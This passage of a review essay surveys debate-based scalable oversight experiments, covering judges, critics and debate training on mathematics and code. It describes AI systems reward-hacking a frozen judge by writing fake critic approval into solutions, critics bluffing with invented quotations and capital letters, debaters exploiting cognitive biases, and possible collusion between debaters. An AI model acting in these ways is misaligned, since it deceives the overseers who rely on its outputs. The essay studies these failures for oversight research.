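Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow their instructions and reason reliably. They write that debate and Disagreement Resolution are similarly vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. The assumption is reasonable for someone who wants better answers from models they already trust, but not for scalable oversight, where part of the overseer's job is to find out whether the models are honest.

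Disagreement Resolution also seems more vulnerable to a dishonest model than debate is. Suppose a dishonest model says that 221 is prime and an honest one says that it isn't. In a debate, the honest model keeps arguing and can eventually point out that 221 is 13 × 17. Under Disagreement Resolution, the dishonest model only has to persuade the honest one to agree. GPT-4o tends to abandon right and wrong answers alike, which suggests that this wouldn't be very difficult. The judge then sees two experts in agreement, and if it behaves like GPT-4o-mini, it will accept their answer.

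Jiang and colleagues also made one adviser more persuasive, or told it to flatter the other. On one of the tests, accuracy was then between 67% and 71%, close to its previous level. But these advisers were still defending answers they had reached themselves. A model that can identify the right answer but deliberately argues for the wrong one could choose arguments that exploit its partner's weaknesses.

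Debate doesn't fully protect against such a model either. An honest opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw, and a weak judge may not recognise the flaw when it is pointed out. The judges in Jiang's experiment did no better than chance even though, as far as anyone knows, the debaters weren't trying to deceive them, so protection against dishonesty would have helped those judges little.

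Chen's cooperative protocol may be a workable compromise. When the models disagree at the start, each still has an answer to defend, so the judge hears a case for both even if one model concedes a lot. The protocol doesn't address errors that the models share from the start. To test it, researchers could secretly instruct one of the two models to defend a wrong answer by any means, run the same questions under all three protocols, and compare how often the judge in each accepts the wrong answer.

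## Whether a judge does better after hearing opposed debaters

Biased debaters are a problem for oversight only if they lead the judge to a worse decision. The judges Jiang and colleagues tested did no better than chance after a debate, but judges in other experiments have done much better. Much of the difference comes from what the judge can see and what the researchers compare the debate with.

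### Hidden texts and dishonest consultants

Before 2025, the clearest gains came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text and the judge could not. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about science fiction stories, quoting short passages to a judge who had not read them. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, but when GPT-4 did the arguing, the figures were 78% and 80%. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions and found a gain with model debaters. Human judges scored 88% after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help, and model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*,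 tested model judges on nine tasks, including six in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Judges did better after debate than after consultancy on all nine, but on those six, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone.

These comparisons favor debate because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, however much the consultant knew. Michael and colleagues chose this arrangement because it gives both methods the same starting odds and imitates the worst case of training on human approval, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones and the model learns only to sound right.

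An ordinary assistant argues for the answer it has reached, which is often correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the consultant that Kenton and colleagues used, picked the right answer to 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden, so a judge who always accepted its choice would have scored the same. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy, so debate would have to improve on that situation.

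Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at the cases in which the model had argued for its own choice. Without an opponent, the judge believed the model about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, the judge did much better when the model was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. Which arrangement wins overall depends on how often the model is right. If that share is *a*, the judge's accuracy is

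*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*,

where *r* is the judge's accuracy when the model is right and *w* is its accuracy when the model is wrong. Suppose that *r* is 90% and *w* is 30% in a consultancy, and that an opponent changes these to 80% and 60%. With a model that is right half the time, debate wins by 70% to 60%. With one that is right 84% of the time, consultancy wins by about 80% to 77%. Something like this happened on the questions about hidden texts, where the model chose correctly 88% of the time and judges were more accurate without an opponent.

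If the judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, the kind of error it makes matters as well as its overall accuracy. Accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues regard the judge's ability to notice a strong model's errors as perhaps the most important result.

People show a similar trade-off when they are told that a model is usually, but not always, right. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered questions outside their expertise with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of the questions right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, and then everyone could question it freely. Reading both arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it did improve accuracy on questions the model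 had got wrong.

This was not quite a debate, since neither argument was written in reply to the other. But it sets a useful standard, because an oversight method should at least do better than accepting the model's answer unchecked. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who could check GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### A critic that may agree

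In their May 2026 experiments, Elasky and colleagues had a proposer write a solution and argue for it. In the debates, a critic running on the same model then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, the judge, saw the problem, the solution and all the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The judge had no hidden text to reconstruct, and no consultant was told to mislead it. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. A computer could check every solution.

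The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1. For each type of answer, right and wrong, they calculated

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* and *R* are precision and recall, as defined earlier, for the judge's verdicts of that type. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41. A judge who accepts 60 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 75% and a macro-F1 of 69.

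The table shows how much macro-F1 rose when a critic joined the proposer and, in a sample of cases where the judge's verdict was correct, how often the judge checked the solution for itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
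| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two changes are not. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, because that prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic. In all three successful pairings, the critic helped mainly by exposing wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right solutions that it rejected hardly changed.

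Elasky and colleagues conclude that for a critic to help, it must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge would be after reading the solution alone. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. In every pairing, a model could check solutions better than it could write them, so that was not enough to produce a gain.

The judge must also treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. If a critic says that 221 is divisible by 13, the judge can do the division or go with whichever side sounds more confident. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked less themselves after hearing a critic.

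Both conditions were met in three pairings and neither was met in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues describe the rule as a hypothesis that fits their five cases.

In the successful pairings, the judge scored within three points of the critic. This suggests that the judge added little to what the critic already knew, and that an overseer could have used the critic's verdict directly. A judge is useful as a safeguard against a dishonest critic, but nobody had told this critic to mislead.

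A critic that may agree also gives the judge information that an assigned opponent can't. Suppose 70% of solutions are right, and a critic objects to 20% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. After an objection, the chance that the solution is right falls to

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 37%.

An opponent told to disagree objects to every solution, so the objection alone leaves the chance at 70%. The judge can learn only from the content of the argument. The gains in this experiment are therefore better evidence for independent checking than for opposition itself.

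Argument beyond the opening statements added no measurable benefit. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, the judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one. People judging debates about texts they cannot see may need more rounds. In a quarter of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

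### People and models as judges

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges and collected 507 human judgments across five procedures. For the main comparison, 92 people read a debate and 80 questioned a single consultant, who again argued for the false statement half the time.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, a statistically significant change (*p* = .028). This means that a change at least this large would have a 2.8% probability if debate made no difference. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Under consultancy, where people heard only one side, accuracy did not change detectably (51.3% to 48.8%), but people's average confidence in their answers rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

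The result for debate is encouraging but modest. If 92 people answered by tossing a coin, there would be about a 9% chance of at least as many correct answers as the debate group gave. The gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy is also small enough to be chance. The gains differ more clearly, but the people who read debates started ten points lower and so had more room to improve.

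*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a larger study, reports a similar result from 448 debates and 448 consultancies about COVID-19, a topic on which many people already have firm opinions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultants who agreed with a person's existing belief often reinforced it whether or not it was true, and those who disagreed often met resistance.

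Models gave Carro and colleagues a more mixed picture. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after reading a debate.

| Judge | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | .068 |
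| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% (*p* = .041) under consultancy, in which the judge hears only one advocate. It fell about as much after a debate, so opposition is unlikely to be the cause of the decline. Gemma, a much smaller model, ended slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

The study's title says that humans correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. Part of that difference may come from how accurate each group was before the debate. Among the people who read debates, 35% of those who began wrong corrected their answer, and 11% of those who began right abandoned it. By Lee's rule for disputed answers, a group that changes its mind at those rates gains only if its initial accuracy is below about 77%. If it had started at 85%, as Claude did, it would have fallen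 to about 81%. People might therefore also have looked like poor judges if they had started out as accurate as Claude. GPT-5.2 started at almost the same level as Claude and improved, so the judge's own ability must also matter.

Carro and colleagues also lowered the models' starting accuracy by instructing half of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Five of the larger models then started with between 50% and 54% accuracy. Debate significantly improved two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro (to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (to 60.9%), and barely changed the other three. These results are weak evidence about real beliefs, because the prompt told each judge both to answer from the assigned perspective and to give it up if the debate offered good enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

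Combining human verdicts helped. When the researchers took the majority vote of groups of three people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it (*p* = .028). Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

### Debaters who exploit a judge's biases

A debater can also persuade a judge for reasons unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers had often thought that person guilty. Each side gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. Both could interpret the evidence differently but not invent any.

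The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases:

- *Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first.
- *Verbosity bias* is a preference for longer answers.
- *Fallacy oversight* is a failure to notice bad logic, such as a false choice between two options.
- *Pro-jargon bias* is a tendency to trust technical language.

The researchers used one unaltered debate for each of four stories. For each story and bias, they also made two versions that altered the true side and two that altered the false side, for a total of 68 debates. They tested the altered debates on six language models before showing them to people. They kept an altered debate only if the change moved at least one model's verdict towards the altered side and none away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version.

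In the main experiment, 369 people each read one debate and named the guilty suspect, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. The rhetorical alterations moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (*p* = .002, 95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). With a shift of that size, a judge who would otherwise name the culprit half the time would do so about 41% of the time if the false side used the rhetoric and about 59% if the true side did.

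The estimates for the individual biases ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was significant on its own, so the experiment doesn't show which kinds of rhetoric sway the judge. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so a judge swayed by them was not necessarily biased.

The design has a larger weakness as a test of debate. The researchers altered one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to object that an argument was circular or that a technical term meant nothing. Debate is supposed to protect the judge through such replies. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to this rhetoric when an opponent argues about the evidence, but a debater who pointed out the tricks might have reduced the effect.

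There is some evidence that pointing out the alterations would help. The 88 people who correctly identified the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so people may have been more likely to call a side biased once they had rejected it.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the mysteries where it spoke first may have been easier. This problem doesn't affect the 8.6-point result, because the researchers altered both sides of every story.

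### Arguing for what one believes

Debate would be safer if models argued more convincingly for what they believe, because an honest debater would then have an advantage. Carro and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiments on moral and opinion questions, described earlier. Four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, debated each other on both sides of every question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more convincing when they argued for what they believed.

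The judge's own views could explain part of this. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, Haiku chose the same side in 84.5% of its verdicts on a given question, regardless of which models were debating or which side each took. Models trained on similar material often share opinions, so Haiku may have tended to agree with the debaters' original positions. If it did, debaters would win more often when defending those positions, even if sincerity didn't affect how well they argued.

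The ratings of argument quality mentioned earlier fit this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared the arguments without knowing which position the debater held. It usually found the arguments against that position clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more direct attacks on the other side. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt how far this comparison applies to models. A simpler possibility is that an unpopular position needs more support. Either way, a judge who favors better-constructed arguments could end up favoring insincere ones.

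When Carro and colleagues let the models choose a side and described a judge who disagreed with them, the models often chose the judge's side. They rarely abandoned their own position when given no description of the judge. Letting debaters choose their answers avoids forcing them to defend falsehoods, but a debater that has been told the judge's prejudices may still argue against its own position.

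None of these questions had a correct answer, so the study can't show whether sincerity helps a judge find the truth. On questions that do have one, Kenton and colleagues found that every debater they tested was more persuasive when assigned the right answer. Capable models are usually right about such questions, so a debater arguing for what it believes would mostly be arguing for the right answer too. But if both debaters shared a misconception, the one defending it would be more persuasive.

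### When an opponent informs and when it misleads

An opponent is most useful when it produces a fact that the other side is hiding. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies where the judge was wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent who had read the story could have quoted that evidence. Software marked each genuine quotation, so the judge didn't have to trust either debater. A failing test case for a computer program works the same way, because the judge can follow the program's steps on that input and see what goes wrong.

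This protection depends on the honest debater arguing well. In 46% of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence. To make debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had models write up to 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the side with the right answer gained more than the other side. However, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Liu's experiment improved the rhetoric of only one debater, so in this respect it is closer to Khan's consultancies than to the debates.

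Opposition is most likely to mislead a judge who already has the right answer and can't check the arguments against it. An assigned opponent attacks that answer just as hard as it would attack a wrong one. A judge who has worked out that 221 is 13 × 17 gains nothing from hearing a case that it is prime, and a judge who can't multiply may be talked out of a correct guess that it isn't. Gemma's fall from 72.3% to 47.5% looks like a case of a judge being talked out of correct answers. Jiang's experiment also fits this pattern, since the weakest judges did better when the advisers cooperated and the stronger ones did slightly better with debate.

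Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge, but not so much more that the judge can't follow them. Kenton's results are consistent with this, because debate didn't help the weakest judge or a judge as strong as the debaters. But the human judges don't fit this idea well. Carro and colleagues assume that the gap was widest for them, yet they improved more than any of the unprompted models. A single scale of capability doesn't distinguish lacking a fact from being unable to follow an argument. A person may know less than Gemma about supersonic aircraft and still be far better at noticing that one side hasn't answered the other.

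Elasky and colleagues recommend that, before relying on a critic, developers test whether it classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks what it says. Developers can run these tests only on questions with known answers, so they would have to assume that the critic and judge behave the same way on the questions where oversight matters most. That assumption is riskier if training rewards the critic for winning. The model debaters in these experiments were instructed to persuade, and Khan's also had help choosing their arguments, but none had learned from thousands of verdicts what a particular judge will believe.

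## What training models to oppose each other does to their accuracy

Training lets a debater carry what it learns about a judge from one debate to the next. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and an algorithm makes the responses that earned higher rewards more likely. If the reward is a judge's verdict, the model may learn to reason better or to say what the judge will believe.

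An early experiment suggested that having an opponent leads debaters to use more evidence. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about short stories that the judge had not read. The training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, and the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. Models trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent quoted less, and their training did not make the judge more accurate.

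Refutation seems to have contributed little to this. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% when it read speeches for both sides by consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater its answer, so they couldn't test whether training improved the answers a model would choose for itself.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a critic attacked its solutions. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a judge model's verdicts as the training reward. Reward hacking means raising that reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

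The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The team trained on half of them and kept the other half for validation, to test the model on problems it had not trained on. The same model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the solver and the critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the team kept fixed during training. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

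Each round of training went as follows:

1. The solver reasoned privately, then wrote a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The critic read the solution, reasoned privately and wrote a short critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was right. It did this eight times.
4. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. With six votes out of eight, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
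5. The training algorithm updated the model on its performance in both roles.

The solver could choose its own answer, so it never had to defend a false one. The critic in practice always had to oppose the solver, because its reward rose only when the judge turned against the solver.

The team compared this with two other kinds of training. In the first, plain RLAIF, the same judge evaluated the solver without input from a critic. In the second, a program rewarded the solver for matching the correct answer, which shows roughly what the model could achieve with a perfect judge.

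### What the critic changed

| Source of the reward | Peak validation accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Stayed roughly level |
| True answers | 77.3% | Stayed roughly level |

The critic raised the solver's peak accuracy by about two points, which is 45% of the gap between plain RLAIF and training on true answers. The more important result is that without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell. Developers with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but they would have little need for an AI judge.

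To see what was happening to the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 when the judge's verdicts always match the truth, 0 when they are unrelated to it and −1 when they are always wrong. The formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right.

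| Invented example | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before training | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Judge fooled by the solver | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Judge fooled by the critic | 21 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The solver's reward rises when the solver is exploiting the judge and falls when the critic is, but the coefficient falls in both cases. In the real experiment, the coefficient declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

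Without a critic, the solver learned to write the judge's approval into its own solution. It impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. In one problem, a boss keeps adding numbered letters to the top of a pile, a secretary types whichever is on top, and the solver must count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver answered 128 because it counted only the orders in which letter 9 came first. It then added remarks from an imaginary critic who found no flaws, and the judge accepted the answer. The right answer is 704, because the secretary might already have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss might bring it later in the afternoon. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

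Solvers trained with a critic did not develop this habit, though they still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Two other attempts to help the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of evaluating one, the solver learned to exploit it even faster. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

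The critic may not explain all of the improvement. The team ran debate training four times, plain RLAIF three times and training on true answers once. They calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had a higher peak than plain RLAIF, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. For debate, they also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Smaller updates could delay reward hacking even if the critic did nothing. Running plain RLAIF at the lower learning rate would show how much of the delay came from the smaller updates.

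### Honest and hostile instructions

The most direct evidence about an adversarial stance comes from two versions of the critic's instructions. The "Honest Broker" prompt told the critic to put the truth first, to confirm correct solutions, and to treat misleading the judge as a failure. The "Incentive-Aligned" prompt told it to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If it found no error, it was to point out the part that most needed checking, without suggesting that the solution was correct.

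After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way. They pointed out steps the solver had skipped and nitpicked the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Early in training, they often conceded that a solution was correct, but they rarely did so by the end.

Training gradually removes the honesty requested in the prompt because confirming a correct solution can hardly ever earn the critic a higher reward than attacking it. Suppose a solution is correct and all eight votes would go to the solver. A critic that honestly confirms the solution gets a reward of zero, while a critic whose quibble wins over a single vote gets 0.125.

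This supports part of the view that framing matters little in itself, since the wording of the instruction had no visible effect once the reward favoured attack. It also shows that a model can become adversarial without anyone asking it to. The comparison is fairly limited because it rests on a partly automated reading of transcripts, and only one of the four main debate runs used the hostile prompt. The reward was also adversarial in both conditions, so the result doesn't show that the two prompts would have the same effect on a critic rewarded for honesty.

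The team also tried telling the solver to give a convincing but wrong answer. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily. One response included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in the ordinary runs. Solving the problem was probably an easier way to convince the judge than constructing a persuasive mistake. A critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, because the judge kept accepting them. The reward trained the models to do whatever won more votes, even when that meant ignoring instructions to lie or to be honest.

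Competition for an audience can have a similar effect even when the competitors never attack each other. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Misleading content increased even though the models were instructed to remain truthful. The share of Qwen3-8B's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to between 4.0% and 4.8%, depending on the training method. Llama 3.1 8B's share fell, but harmful content increased in the other nine combinations of model and measure. These models had no opponent to expose a false claim, so the results are closer to trained consultancy than to debate.

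### Critics that win by bluffing

An opponent protects the judge only if it doesn't exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, DeepMind's critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post about the experiment that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

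Word limits prevented the collapse but didn't make the critic honest. With the 150-word limit, the critic still used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy remained stable. The limits also have a drawback, because a critic that has found a subtle error may need more than 150 words to explain it to a weaker judge.

The bluffing was much worse when the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Most of its valid objections concerned copying mistakes. Although the judge was easily swayed, its verdicts were still more accurate than without a critic, and the solver's accuracy also held up better.

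Letting the solver rebut the critic helped further. With a rebuttal, the solver trained under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained under the normal judge without a rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage. In one debate, the critic vaguely questioned a correct use of calculus, the solver replied that the step was standard and explained what it established, and the judge accepted the solution. But the solver also learned to use capital letters and to accuse the critic in its rebuttals.

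These results depend on distinguishing the solver's accuracy from the critic's honesty. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment that another team ran at about the same time. That team trained a version of Qwen3 on easier competition problems, again with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

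A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If the solver is right with probability *a*, its average reward is

*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *w*,

where *p* and *w* are the chances that the judge accepts a right and a wrong solution. Suppose a bluffing critic has cut *p* to 30% and *w* to 10%. A solver that is right 60% of the time earns 0.22, and one that is right 80% of the time earns 0.26. The judge rejects most correct solutions, but the solver still earns more by being right. The incentive disappears only if the judge accepts right and wrong solutions equally often, and it reverses if the judge prefers the wrong ones.

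DeepMind's experiment ended with a better judge than the other team's. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems before training, and they think this is why the team limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. The limit may have changed how the critic learned to argue, but the two experiments also used different judges, prompts and debate formats.

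Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't necessarily see a critic that lies as malfunctioning. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the test of the critic is whether its attacks make that answer more accurate. However, they consider the capital letters and exaggerated claims a serious limitation, because these look like attempts to hack the judge.

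This argument is less reassuring when one model plays both roles, because the model that learns to invent quotations as a critic is the same one developers would release as a solver. The solver's improved accuracy suggests that bluffing didn't replace its mathematical reasoning, but the experiment didn't test whether the model had become less honest in other situations. The team studied debate partly because rewarding a model for exploiting its supervision could make it misbehave more widely. Rewarding a critic's successful bluffs could carry the same risk.

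### A critic trained on true answers

The critic might have bluffed because it couldn't tell good solutions from bad ones. To test whether it could, the team froze the solver and trained the critic separately, using the true answers.

One version rewarded the critic for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. The critic learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. The other version rewarded the critic when the judge reached the true verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as expose wrong ones. The critic improved only slowly in this version. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its vote too rarely.

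The model's reasoning was therefore not the main obstacle. It could learn to recognise a wrong answer, but reaching the right verdict didn't make it much more convincing to this judge. Rewarding honesty may not be enough to produce an honest critic. If the judge responds more to emphasis than to a good explanation, even a critic rewarded for true verdicts might learn to persuade it with emphasis, such as capital letters.

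### Whether the critic needs training at all

The benefit could come from having a critic at all, even one not trained to win. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group studying scalable oversight, tested this without changing the models. They used best-of-n selection, in which a model writes many responses and a program keeps the one that the judge scores highest. This imitates one effect of training by favouring whatever the judge rewards.

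The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a total of 28 programming problems, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles. It wrote 50 solutions to each, and 50 critiques of every solution. A weaker model scored each pair of solution and critique. The researchers could then select the solution that scored best against a typical critique or against the most damaging of several critiques.

The two methods can choose different solutions. Suppose the judge gives solution A a score of 0.8 after a typical critique and 0.3 after the most damaging one, while solution B scores 0.7 and 0.6. A method that uses the score after a typical critique chooses A, while one that uses the score after the most damaging critique chooses B. If damaging critiques tend to expose real errors, the second method should choose correct solutions more often.

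With no critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy on the programming problems but raised it by 20 points on the puzzles. Adding an ordinary critic made the drop on the programming problems smaller and also helped on the proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made essentially no further difference. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small benefit, and Arcadia Alignment notes that harder questions or stronger selection might reveal one.

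A rebuttal improved accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Debate also worked better than giving the solver more thinking tokens on the first two tasks, but worse on the proofs. The critic may have done less well because it could not reason privately. It often named several supposed flaws and withdrew them before it found a real one, by which time the judge had good reason to distrust it.

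In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, training the solver against a frozen critic worked no better than having no critic. This may be because a solver can discover a trick during training that works against the same critic on thousands of problems. Best-of-n selection can't build up such a trick because it only chooses among solutions that an unchanged model would already write for one question.

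Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that persuasive tricks carry over easily to new problems. When they trained the solver on true answers, it earned a much higher reward on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when an AI judge gave the rewards. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses whatever the problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A solver that has learned to fool the judge about geometry may be able to use the same tricks for algebra.

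Training can also fail altogether. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained models under the prover-estimator rules described earlier, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no useful information. This is weak evidence about more capable models, because the debaters were copies of Llama 3.2 1B, which is so small that it sometimes failed to state a valid probability.

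### What mathematics with checkable answers can't show

Competition mathematics is unusually favourable to a solver that gives correct answers. Each problem has one right answer, and DeepMind's judge could find about two-thirds of those answers on its own, so it could often check a persuasive solver's answer by doing the calculation itself. A judge can't calculate whether an essay is well written or a research plan is promising, so sounding right may be the easiest way to win on those tasks.

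The task also tests only part of the theory behind debate, in which the judge has to check just one small claim. Here the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A flawed argument can end in the right answer, so the judge often had more to do, and might have to solve the whole problem even after the critic exposed a bad step. The experiment may therefore understate how much a critic could help under better rules. A solver can also earn the full reward for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, and the accuracy figures would count it as a success.

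The answer key helped both the judge's critics and the researchers. DeepMind's team did not use the true answers to reward the solver in debate, but they used them to see that accuracy collapsed when the critic could write without limit. A team training a model to do open-ended research could try the same word limits, but would have no answer key to check whether they worked. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of true answers. That would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not misconceptions that both judges share.

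The solver and critic also had no history of working together against the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton stress that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win, and that already misaligned models could collude. In a mathematics experiment, an answer key would reveal that both players were endorsing wrong solutions, but on a task without one, their agreement could look like evidence that the solution was right.
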